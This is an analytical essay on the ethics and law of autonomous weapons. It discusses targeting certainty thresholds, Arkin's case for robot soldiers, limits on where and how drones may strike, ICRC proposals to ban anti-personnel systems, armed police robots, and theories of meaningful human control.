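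In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends thresholds against the charge that they are arbitrary and derives a threshold of one half in the simplest case. The formula gives the same figure when b and c are equal. A drone at 66 per cent would meet this threshold, but the harm of killing the people in a bus plainly outweighs the good of destroying one launcher, so the simplest case is a poor model for this decision.

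The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, argues that how certain a soldier must be before attacking depends on the threat. If a soldier sees three armed men who pose no immediate danger, he should attack only if he is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and reasonable belief is enough if they seem about to attack many more. Even reasonable belief needs evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it, and it justifies an attack only if the soldier can't wait to learn more. Haque sets such demanding standards because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous one.

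Schmitt and Schauss also let the stakes affect the required certainty, but they accept more doubt as the military value of the target rises. A suspected commander may therefore be a lawful target on evidence too weak to justify attacking an ordinary fighter. This fits the law of proportionality, under which a greater military advantage can justify more civilian harm. The awkward result is that a civilian driver whose lorry resembles a valuable missile launcher gets less protection than one whose lorry resembles a field kitchen, although neither has done anything to lose it. Haque's view produces a similar inequality, but only where wrongly holding fire would leave other people in danger.

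### A machine with no life to lose

For a soldier, the benefit of hitting a real attacker often includes saving his own life. A guard at a checkpoint, for example, may see a man running at him with something in his hand. If the object is a grenade that would certainly kill the guard, and the guard's life counts the same as the runner's, the threshold for firing is a 50 per cent probability that the man is an attacker. If the man is instead running at an empty vehicle worth a hundredth as much as a life, the threshold is 99 per cent.

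In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin's first reason for thinking that robots could behave better than soldiers is that a robot has no need to shoot first and ask questions later. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he recommends a "first-do-no-harm" strategy, in which the machine takes on risk to protect non-combatants. He notes that armies also teach soldiers to do this, but that some find it difficult in practice. The law also supports such restraint, because Britain's exception for protecting troops gives an uncrewed drone no reason to fire when in doubt if no troops are nearby.

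The drone over the box could use this freedom to fly low past each of the 29 or so vehicles it has flagged and inspect them from the side. Suppose the enemy shoots down three drones during these passes, but the closer look prevents strikes on nine civilian vehicles. Three drones are a modest loss for that result, though most air forces would hesitate to lose three pilots for it.

A machine with no life to lose should therefore accept much more risk to itself before it fires. This argument does not apply to risks to other people. If the drone is protecting a convoy, holding fire endangers the soldiers in it, so b includes their lives.

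An army may also fire more readily when a vehicle has no crew to lose. Many attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, so the army has already accepted losing them, and an operator whose drone is running out of battery may prefer a doubtful target to none. A commander may send drones on intelligence too weak to justify sending a patrol, because a mistake would not kill any of the army's own soldiers. The enemy can also exploit restraint by parking launchers among buses once it learns that the drones hold fire when unsure.

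### The case that robots could do better than soldiers

Arkin holds that robots should break the laws of war less often than people do, but he does not expect them to be perfectly ethical. Lin and colleagues agree, and remark that this "appears to be a low standard to satisfy" given how often troops behave unlawfully. Lee, in *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise treats the ethics of war as a matter of better and worse choices.

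Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster. They also feel no fear or anger. He hopes they will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites this as a likely factor in the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot in a squad might also deter crimes by recording what soldiers do.

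Not all of these advantages are reliable. The language models that Li and colleagues tested tended to select one version of conflicting reports without accounting for the contradiction, which resembles scenario fulfilment without the stress. The absence of anger is a more dependable advantage, but it removes only the anger of the person who would have fired. A commander who wants revenge can still choose the target profile, and the drone will apply it.

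Arkin relies for evidence about soldiers on a survey in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006). The team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between late August and early October 2006. It had surveyed troops since 2003, but this was the first time it asked about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

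About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report doing so. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or obtain important information.

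The table gives the soldiers' answers in 2006 and in a repeat survey a year later, as reported in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011).

| Soldiers who said they | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
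| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

Arkin's summary of the 2006 survey implies that 55 per cent of soldiers would report such a comrade, not 44 per cent. Either figure is alarming, but soldiers may have hidden what they did, even in an anonymous survey, and much of the survey measures attitudes rather than conduct. It did not count wrongful killings or attacks on the wrong target, and it was not designed to detect errors such as mistaking a lorry for a launcher. An airborne drone also can't commit some of the crimes that soldiers can, such as kicking a prisoner.

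Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans, which found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. These figures count witnesses together with those who took part, so they don't give a rate of wrongful killing either. To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need to give soldiers and machines comparable decisions and count the wrongful attacks by each.

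Human conduct can improve too. In late 2007 and early 2008, commanders of a US brigade in Iraq led 60- to 90-minute discussions of ethical problems, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. Reports of needless property damage fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained brigade as a control, so changes in the fighting may explain part of the difference. Still, a fair comparison would be between the robot and well-trained soldiers, perhaps aided by software that can block their attacks but not start any.

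Warner and colleagues also found that frequent and intense combat predicted unethical behaviour better than anything else they measured. Post-traumatic stress disorder was not a significant predictor once they controlled for combat. This gives some support to Arkin, because it suggests robots could do the most good by replacing soldiers in the heaviest fighting. But smoke, damage and deception are also worst there, so a classifier's test results are least reliable in those conditions.

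Arkin thinks robots will outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they meet international standards. If robots ever do outperform soldiers, he argues, there may be a moral duty to use them. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies have a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities.

Even then, doing better than soldiers would not be enough to justify every attack. If frightened troops hit civilian vehicles in half of their strikes, a drone that did so in a third would be an improvement but still far below the threshold. The comparison is a good reason to prefer the drone if the attack will happen anyway, but the commander can usually decide not to attack.

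### Reliable for whom, and at what task

The comparison also depends on where the weapon is used and who uses it. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Nathan Wood gives the example of a rifle that may hardly ever jam in a laboratory but jam more often in a swamp and most often in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the mechanism may still get better results in the desert than a novice in the laboratory. Wood therefore speaks of reliability only for a particular task and particular users.

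An autonomous weapon also depends on a crew. Wood lists a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist among the people who might keep a single robotic rifleman working, and their skill affects how it performs. He therefore compares people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, and rejects a direct comparison between machine and soldier. His argument undermines both the claim that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use anywhere and the claim that they are better than people everywhere. For example, a weapon might beat a human crew at finding radar transmitters at sea and do much worse in a street.

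If reliability standards followed Wood's approach, a useful approval would specify the target, the terrain, the expected traffic and the crew's training instead of giving a single accuracy figure. It would not automatically apply to an army that bought the same drone but trained its crews less well.

Wood's easy case is an autonomous system sent to clear an enemy trench, with tight limits on place and time. An army may shell a purely military trench without making a new judgement for each shell, so he thinks the machine may not need live supervision either. This argument is persuasive about civilians, but less so about soldiers who surrender while the machine is in the trench, because its camera can show raised hands that a gunner several kilometres away can't see.

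### Problems that a better average can hide

Even if careful tests showed that a drone made fewer mistakes than human crews on a given task, its average error rate would not show how those mistakes cluster or who suffers them.

If 100 human crews each examined one unusual lorry a day, with a 1 per cent chance of attacking it by mistake, they would make about one mistake a day in total. If their errors were independent, they would make five or more on only about three days in a thousand. Suppose 100 drones did the same job, all running software with a fault that appears only when the low winter sun casts a certain shadow, on one day in a hundred. They would also average one mistake a day, but all 100 mistakes would happen on the same day, perhaps before anyone noticed the first. An enemy who discovered the trigger might also cause the fault on purpose.

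Test results show how such faults could arise. In Shaya's experiment, a network could identify most vehicles from the ground around them. Every copy of a network that relied on the ground would make mistakes when the ground changed. The classifier that Alblas and colleagues applied to videos from Ukraine was about half as accurate on one video as on another, so a fleet could become much less accurate by moving from one sector to the next. Both findings come from software tests rather than from fleets in combat.

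Human errors also cluster, since some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists, such as unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, can affect a whole unit at once. One correction to shared software can fix every drone, while an army has to retrain soldiers a few at a time. Whether shared software is safer therefore depends on how quickly someone can detect a fault and stop the fleet.

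A weapon can also lower the average risk while raising it for some people. Suppose human crews would wrongly attack about 20 of the 980 civilian vehicles in the box, or 2 per cent, whatever their type. The drone would wrongly attack 0.2 per cent of the 900 cars and buses and 10 per cent of the 80 lorries with pipes or long loads, a total of 1.8 + 8 = 9.8 vehicles. That is half the human total, but the lorry drivers' risk has risen from 2 to 10 per cent.

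Shaya's results make such differences plausible, since the network did worst on the few vehicles with less complete reference images. An army could make a strong case for the drone by pointing to the ten or so vehicles it spares. The lorry drivers could answer that they are being put in greater danger for other people's safety without being asked. Requiring the drone to meet its standard for each common type of vehicle, and not only on average, would remove most of the conflict, though it would mean more testing and more missed targets.

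A lower error rate protects civilians overall only if the number of attacks does not rise enough to cancel it. If soldiers make 10 attacks a month and hit the wrong target in 10 per cent of them, they make one wrongful attack a month. If drones halve the error rate but are so cheap and safe to use that commanders order 30 attacks a month, wrongful attacks rise to 1.5 a month.

The same reasoning applies to starting wars. Lin and colleagues warn that governments may enter conflicts more readily when fewer of their own soldiers' lives are at stake. Arkin lists this among the objections to his view and says he has good answers to it. Yet he also cites research suggesting that killing from a distance makes people less aware that their victims are human, which would strengthen the objection.

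Evidence about the frequency of wars is hard to interpret because wars are rare and states that buy drones differ from other states in many ways. A single incident can support opposite conclusions. After Iran shot down the uncrewed Global Hawk in 2019, the United States prepared strikes and then called them off. A government may find it easier to send an uncrewed aircraft into a dangerous area, but also easier to accept its loss without retaliating. Drones could make it easier for governments to stop a massacre when fear of losing soldiers would otherwise have kept them from intervening. That benefit depends on who owns the drones, since a government planning an unjust invasion would also lose fewer soldiers.

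## Limits on targets, places, times and amounts of force

A commander who can't improve a drone's software can still give the drone an easier task. If the software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a missile launcher, it will make few such mistakes where there are few lorries, so using the same drone may be acceptable on one mission and reckless on another. Weapon designers have restricted weapons to easier tasks for decades. In 1943 the Allies began dropping Fido, an American torpedo that used microphones to steer towards German submarines. The science journalist Nic Fleming counts it among a first wave of autonomous weapons for narrowly defined scenarios. Fido could not distinguish a submarine's propeller from a merchant ship's, so its designers made it stop homing when it came near the surface.

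Such limits have wide support. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft adds a limit on the number of attacks. The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Requiring a person to approve each attack would be a further limit.

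The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, objects that a learning algorithm can override any limits in the original program. That is a danger if the software keeps learning after launch and controls its own limits. But engineers can freeze the software beforehand, and they can build some limits into the hardware. A drone with four bombs can't bomb a fifth vehicle, and one with 40 minutes of battery can't search all day. A limit on area is easier to break, because many drones find their position from satellite signals that an enemy can fake.

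### What each limit achieves

A limit on the **type of target** works best when the target looks unlike anything civilian and its military status is stable. The ICRC contrasts submarines, which differ from merchant ships in shape and sonar signature, with utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which look like the trucks in which civilians flee. The drone in the example may attack only air-defence vehicles, but 34 per cent of the vehicles it flags are civilian, because the limit does not make it better at recognising air-defence vehicles. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, attack to send a weapon after military vehicles where civilian ones could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

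Shrinking the **area** helps less than choosing one with few civilian vehicles per target. An average quarter of the box would hold 5 air-defence vehicles and 245 civilian ones. The drone would make a quarter as many mistakes there, but a flagged vehicle would still have only a 66 per cent chance of being a target. The required chance is 95.2 per cent if a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good. Because the drone's classifier is 95 times as likely to flag a target as a civilian vehicle, it reaches that level only where there are fewer than 95 ÷ 20, or about 5, civilian vehicles for each target. The box has 49. In a fenced airfield with 5 launchers and 10 civilian lorries, the drone would flag 4.75 launchers and 0.1 lorries on average, so a flagged vehicle would be 98 per cent likely to be a launcher.

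A limit on **duration** matters because the commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. Suppose an area contains 20 air-defence vehicles and 60 civilian ones at launch, and 30 more civilian vehicles arrive every hour and stay. After about 70 minutes there would be 95 civilian vehicles, and a flag would no longer be strong enough evidence to justify a strike. The limit also has to work when nobody can reach the weapon. A 1907 treaty required drifting sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if people can't supervise them.

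A cap on the **number of attacks** is the simplest limit to enforce. If an army sent enough drones to attack every flagged vehicle in the box, it could expect 9.8 wrongful strikes. A cap of four attacks lowers this to 4 × 0.34, or about 1.4, but also lowers the expected number of air-defence vehicles hit from 19 to 2.6. Each strike still has a 34 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, so the cap limits the damage without making any strike justified.

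A cap is still useful because it gives people time to discover a fault before the drones repeat it many times. To do this, it has to cover the whole fleet, since 100 drones with a cap of four each could make 400 attacks. Similarly, the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

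Keeping the weapon away from civilians removes most of the harm that a false alarm can do. In an empty desert, a drone that mistakes a rock for a launcher wastes a warhead. But it is hard to know that an area is empty. People too old or ill to leave an evacuated village may stay indoors, where the drone's camera can't see them. Armies can use fences and patrols to keep people out of a small area, but not out of a whole battlefield. This limit may therefore restrict an army more than the other limits do, since much fighting takes place around towns and roads.

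A less destructive **type of weapon** protects bystanders but not the people in a vehicle that the drone has misidentified. In the earlier example of a launcher near a clinic, two people in a parked car each had a 30 per cent chance of dying, and no amount of certainty about the launcher could justify the strike. If a smaller warhead cut their risk to 2 per cent each, the strike would require about 97 per cent certainty. Weapons without explosives can also endanger bystanders. Lundgren and Wood point out that electronic attacks can cause navigation failures and are often hard to confine to military equipment.

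### Four uses compared

The table applies these limits to four weapons.

| Limit | Ship's gun firing at missiles | Drone hunting radars | Sentry gun on a closed border | Drone searching a town for fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets military by nature | Yes | Yes, if the signal is purely military | No, it fires at people | No, it attacks people |
| Small area | Yes, the air around the ship | Possible, but often many kilometres | Yes, a fixed strip | Possible, but with residents inside |
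| Short duration | Yes, during a threat | Yes, until the fuel runs out | Difficult, as guarding is continuous | Possible, but a person's status can change in seconds |
| Few attacks | Usually | Yes, one per self-destroying drone | Possible, with a person resetting it | Yes, one per self-destroying drone |
| No civilians | Usually, at sea | Depends on the site | Only if nobody gets through | No |
| Limited weapon effects | Mostly, over open water | Depends on the warhead | Bullets can travel past the border | Difficult among homes |

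The case for autonomous fire is strongest for the ship's gun. An incoming missile may kill many sailors within seconds, so holding fire is very dangerous, and few civilian objects fly fast and low towards a warship. But these guns have hit the wrong targets. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on the US frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy material and hit the battleship *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the crew ejected.

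A drone that homes in on radars can meet most of the limits if its user knows whether civilian transmitters in the area use similar signals, and whether the target radar stands in a field or on the roof of a block of flats. A drone that homes in on a distinctive military signal can therefore be easier to justify than one that recognises vehicles by their shape, even if the second has more advanced software.

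The sentry gun covers a small, fixed area, but not everyone who crosses a closed border is an attacker. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the heavily guarded border into the South while his own side shot at him. A gun set to fire at anyone crossing would have fired at him too. Refugees and smugglers also cross borders, and neither group is a lawful military target. The gun could instead sound an alarm and shine a light on the intruder, giving guards time to find out who it was.

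The limits are of little use for the drone in the town. Suppose 50 fighters live among 4,950 other people, and the software recognises 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 48 fighters and 50 other residents. Real error rates would probably be higher, because a fighter who has put down his rifle may look like his neighbour. Restricting the search to one street would reduce the number of deaths, but the drone would still be choosing among residents.

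### The Red Cross proposals of August 2026

The ICRC wants to turn two of these limits into binding rules. Its August 2026 working paper for the UN expert group proposed prohibiting the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The prohibition would also cover weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. A separate provision would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The draft report the group was then considering contained neither rule.

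The ICRC (2021) warned that autonomous weapons put both civilians and soldiers at risk, and it has called for binding rules since then. In *Targeting people* (2019), the campaign group Article 36 argued for a ban on targeting people but said this would not resolve every concern. Human Rights Watch (2016) went further and held that only an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons would be enough. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026), a post on its law and policy blog, urged states to revisit the ban on anti-personnel systems.

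The ICRC's main legal reason is that a person's status can change faster than a commander can foresee, and often depends on intentions that sensors can't detect. The ICRC also raises concerns under the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If a swarm of drones attacks a platoon and can't recognise wounds or surrender, the later drones may kill soldiers whom the earlier ones wounded.

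The ICRC also expects some of these weapons to spread from armies to police forces, armed groups or criminals, who may modify or misuse them. It thinks a ban is easier to achieve before armies depend on a weapon. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used either widely in battle. They only restricted landmines at first, and in 1996 they tightened the rules to require measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most states found this insufficient for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them in 1997, but anti-vehicle mines remained legal. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites the same precedent.

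The history of mines is good evidence that limits on use can fail when armies are under pressure. But a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons may be harder to check than a ban on mines. An inspector can examine a mine's fuse, but a software update may be enough to turn a drone that attacks vehicles into one that attacks people.

One objection to the ICRC's rule is that it would allow a drone to destroy a tank, which may kill the whole crew, but forbid the same drone to attack one soldier on foot. Lundgren and Wood acknowledge that anti-materiel weapons can be lethal by design, but think that aiming at vehicles greatly simplifies the moral and legal questions. They are right about identification, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter and does not become civilian when its crew put down their rifles. But the crew can still surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. The rule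 would be better if it also forbade a second autonomous strike on a vehicle that has already been hit, unless a person has checked it.

A further objection is that soldiers are lawful targets. Artillery kills them without anyone examining each soldier, so it may seem odd to forbid a more precise machine from doing the same. The ICRC's claim that realistic lawful uses against people are hard to imagine is partly a prediction about technology, and a future machine might recognise surrender better than a frightened soldier does. Under a ban, an army with too few soldiers to hold a trench line would lose a useful defence. The ICRC can answer that treaties have often banned weapons with some lawful uses because their overall risks were too great. Armies could still attack soldiers with weapons that people aim. This answer is persuasive for now, because the benefit depends on a machine that nobody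 has shown to exist, while the risks arise with much simpler machines.

The restriction to objects that are military by nature would also exclude civilian objects that an army has put to military use. A pickup carrying ammunition to the front may be a lawful target, but an autonomous drone could not attack it. This would favour armed groups that rely on pickups over armies that drive tanks, and it might encourage armies to move equipment in civilian lorries. These drawbacks are limited, because a pilot could still attack the pickup after seeing what it carried. Dropping the restriction would endanger farmers and builders who drive the same model.

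### Disabling or capturing instead of killing

Even when soldiers are lawful targets, an attacker can sometimes stop them without killing them. Jean Pictet, an ICRC lawyer who helped prepare the 1949 Geneva Conventions, held that armies should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him, if the less harmful option would achieve the same result. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who join the fighting adopted a version of this principle. Several military lawyers rejected it as a police rule that does not belong in war. Israel's Supreme Court, however, had ruled in 2006 that forces may not attack a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means, such as arrest.

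Much of the resistance to a duty to capture comes from the danger to the soldiers who would have to carry it out. An uncrewed vehicle removes some of that danger, which strengthens the moral case for attempting a capture, though the attempt may still fail. In 2023, near Bakhmut in Ukraine, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines. The drone made the surrender possible, but people understood his gestures and chose to spare him. An autonomous drone would need to recognise such gestures, and troops would have to be close enough to take the prisoner.

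A general duty to capture would therefore be too demanding for most drones. A narrower moral duty is more realistic. If a machine can achieve the same military result by disabling a target, and the extra risk falls only on the machine, it should do so. For example, a drone might destroy an air-defence vehicle's radar antenna instead of its cab, so that the vehicle could no longer guide missiles but the crew might live.

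Disabling weapons can also make imperfect recognition easier to accept. Suppose the drone could puncture a vehicle's tyres without injuring anyone. If stranding a civilian vehicle were only as bad as stranding a launcher is good, the required certainty would fall from 95.2 to 50 per cent. A flagged vehicle with a 66 per cent chance of being a launcher would then meet the requirement. But stranding a family under shellfire could be far worse than stranding a launcher is good, so this weapon would also need limits on where it could be used. Commanders might also use it much more often because each mistake seemed minor.

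The law restricts the choice of milder weapons. Police may use tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare, and lasers that permanently blind are illegal even though they don't kill. In defining unnecessary suffering, the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta discusses the availability of alternative means and weapons that make death inevitable. Lundgren and Wood prefer "less lethal" to "non-lethal" because designers can rarely guarantee that a weapon won't kill. For instance, a net that stops a motorcyclist can break his neck.

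### Armed police robots

Police may not shoot a sleeping murderer, although an army may bomb enemy soldiers while they sleep. The UN's 1990 principles on firearms allow officers to shoot people only for reasons such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are insufficient. The ICRC thinks anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably be incompatible with these human-rights standards, and Human Rights Watch expects them to face serious obstacles in meeting them. A target profile can describe a person with a gun, but police also have to judge whether he is about to use it and whether talking might stop him.

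The best-known cases involve robots under remote control. In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police used a bomb-disposal robot to carry about half a kilogram of explosive towards him, then detonated it and killed him. The police chief said that other options would have put officers in grave danger. The gunman had threatened to kill more officers, so he was certainly a threat to life, but it is less clear that the threat was imminent, because he was cornered and officers could stay behind cover. The robot also gave police more reason to look for alternatives, because it might have been able to deliver tear gas instead of explosives without exposing an officer to gunfire.

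In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other available option. The police said they had no plans to arm the robots with guns but might fit them with explosives. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision and barred lethal use for the time being. The policy's wording resembled the ordinary standard for deadly force, so the dispute was largely about whether having the robots ready would make police more willing to decide that the standard was met.

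Robots with less lethal weapons have caused similar disputes. In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a plan to put remotely operated Taser drones in schools. It paused the project within days, and nine members of its ethics board resigned. A stun gun is far less dangerous than a bomb, but putting a drone in every school would bring weapons into thousands of buildings that will never have a gunman.

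The rarity of attackers is an even greater problem for a robot that chooses whom to shoot. Suppose it meets one attacker for every 9,999 harmless people, recognises 95 per cent of attackers and mistakes one harmless person in a thousand for an attacker. It would flag about ten harmless people for each attacker it met, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would be harmless. Some might be people holding phones or plain-clothes officers holding guns.

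## Human control and the points at which it is exercised

A commander who limits a drone's targets, area and flying time already has some control over what it attacks. People disagree about whether that is enough or whether someone must also judge each attack as it happens. Much of the argument concerns the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013.

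### What the phrase asks of people

In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper, which described letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step". The ministry thought such an attack could be entirely legal. Article 36 argued that because somebody sets instructions for every weapon, the promise meant little unless control was meaningful and applied to individual attacks. This would require planners to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person to start the attack deliberately, and those responsible to answer for the result.

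A later background paper by Article 36 (2016) adds that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer recommends it, without understanding why, is not really in control. Taken together, the two papers ask for four things:

- **Knowledge of the system.** The commander knows what the drone will treat as a missile launcher, including some lorries with pipes on the roof.
- **Knowledge of the situation.** The commander knows who is in the search area and what a strike would do to them.
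- **Time.** Somebody can take in the facts and think before the weapon hits.
- **Power to act.** Somebody can refuse the attack or stop it.

Having one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. A commander who fully understands the drone can't stop it if the enemy has jammed the radio, and an operator with a reliable radio link may approve a strike on a lorry because nobody told him about the pipes.

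Article 36 concedes that "meaningful" is vague, and says the word marks a threshold that governments still have to define. The phrase "meaningful human control" also became vaguer as it spread. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without them, the phrase could refer to control over the weapon as a whole. A commander who can order a drone home at any moment might have that kind of control without having considered any of the vehicles it strikes.

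How much control is enough also depends on its purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) name three purposes: preventing unlawful attacks, making someone accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Better software could do some of the work of preventing unlawful attacks, but it couldn't make a machine's decision a moral agent's. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a similar split between people who see control as a way to comply with the existing laws of war and people who see it as an additional requirement. The second group has to explain what would still be wrong with a weapon that met every existing rule.

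### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) contains the most detailed theory of meaningful human control. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of personal responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to help a stranger sees the reason to help but can't act on it, so the process doesn't respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to weapons.

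**Tracking** requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is how the system would behave in different circumstances, such as whether it would hold fire if children were beside the target. A good record does not prove that a system would pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Shaya's radar network had the same weakness, since it could identify most vehicles from the ground around them.

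**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it does and what effects it may have. That person must be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving.

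Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know that the drone confuses some lorries with launchers but assume that commanders will deal with the problem. The commanders accept responsibility for every strike but believe that the drone hardly ever makes mistakes. In this case, no one both understands the drone's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for its strikes.

An attack can satisfy both conditions and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. This is sensible, because her control is part of what makes her guilty. The theory's more serious limitation is that it doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count when people disagree. An engineer can't derive an acceptable error rate from it.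 The theory is better at showing which part of human control is lost when circumstances change.

### The drone with its link and without it

While the link works, the drone over the box sends a picture of each vehicle it flags, and an operator approves or rejects the attack. If a bus stops beside a launcher, the operator can see it and refuse. If headquarters agrees to a ceasefire, someone can tell the operator to bring the drone home. The system responds to both reasons only because it includes the operator. Tracking is therefore good for facts that appear in the picture or reach the operator in some other way, and poor for others, such as the presence of people inside a house.

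A working radio link helps less with tracing. An operator who has been told only that the classifier is 99 per cent accurate may not realise that a third of the vehicles it flags are civilian. Even if the link works perfectly, tracing fails unless a commander or someone else in the chain both knows this and accepts responsibility for the strikes.

If the enemy jams the link and the drone goes on searching, it still responds to a vehicle's shape and to the edge of the box, because the commander's instructions cover both. It can't respond to the ceasefire, and it will respond to a bus beside the launcher only if programmers wrote a rule about bystanders and the camera recognises the bus. Tracking is now much worse, and the operator may not know which vehicle the drone is about to attack.

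Tracing may still be possible after the jamming. If the commander knew the drone would attack alone once the link failed, understood its error rate and launched it anyway, the strikes trace back to that decision. But if the commander believed a jammed drone would fly home, because nobody had mentioned a software change, the strikes don't trace back to the commander. They may instead trace back to whoever made the change, if that person understood what it would do in combat and accepted responsibility for it.

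Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that changing the surroundings can improve control as much as changing the machine. Their civilian example is a separate lane for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Fencing an airfield similarly improves control over the drone.

### From the drawing board to recall

People make decisions about an autonomous weapon long before it encounters a target. The table covers the stages from the drone's design to the end of a mission.

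| Stage | What people decide | What they can't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the drone does when its link fails | Where an army will use it |
| Testing | Which conditions to try and how many errors to accept | How it behaves in conditions nobody tried |
| Legal review | Whether the army may use it, and with what restrictions | The facts of any particular attack |
| Mission planning | The target profile, area, time limit and weapon | Which vehicles it will meet |
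| Launch | Whether to send it now | What will change during the flight |
| Supervision | Whether to approve or stop an attack | What the camera doesn't show |
| Recall | Whether to end the mission early | Whether the order will arrive |

People working at the early stages, such as design, have months to think but know nothing about the particular vehicle that the drone will strike, while the operator may see that vehicle but have only seconds to decide. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) holds that control matters most during use, and that the purpose of the design stage is to make such control possible. For example, if engineers leave out a way to abort an attack, even a well-trained operator cannot abort one.

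Public attention tends to go to the operator. In a scenario from Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, an autonomous weapon kills six non-combatants and everyone asks whether its operator had control. The article argues that people should also ask about the developers and the planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas. This is good advice, because replacing the operator would not correct a bad rule about where the weapon may strike.

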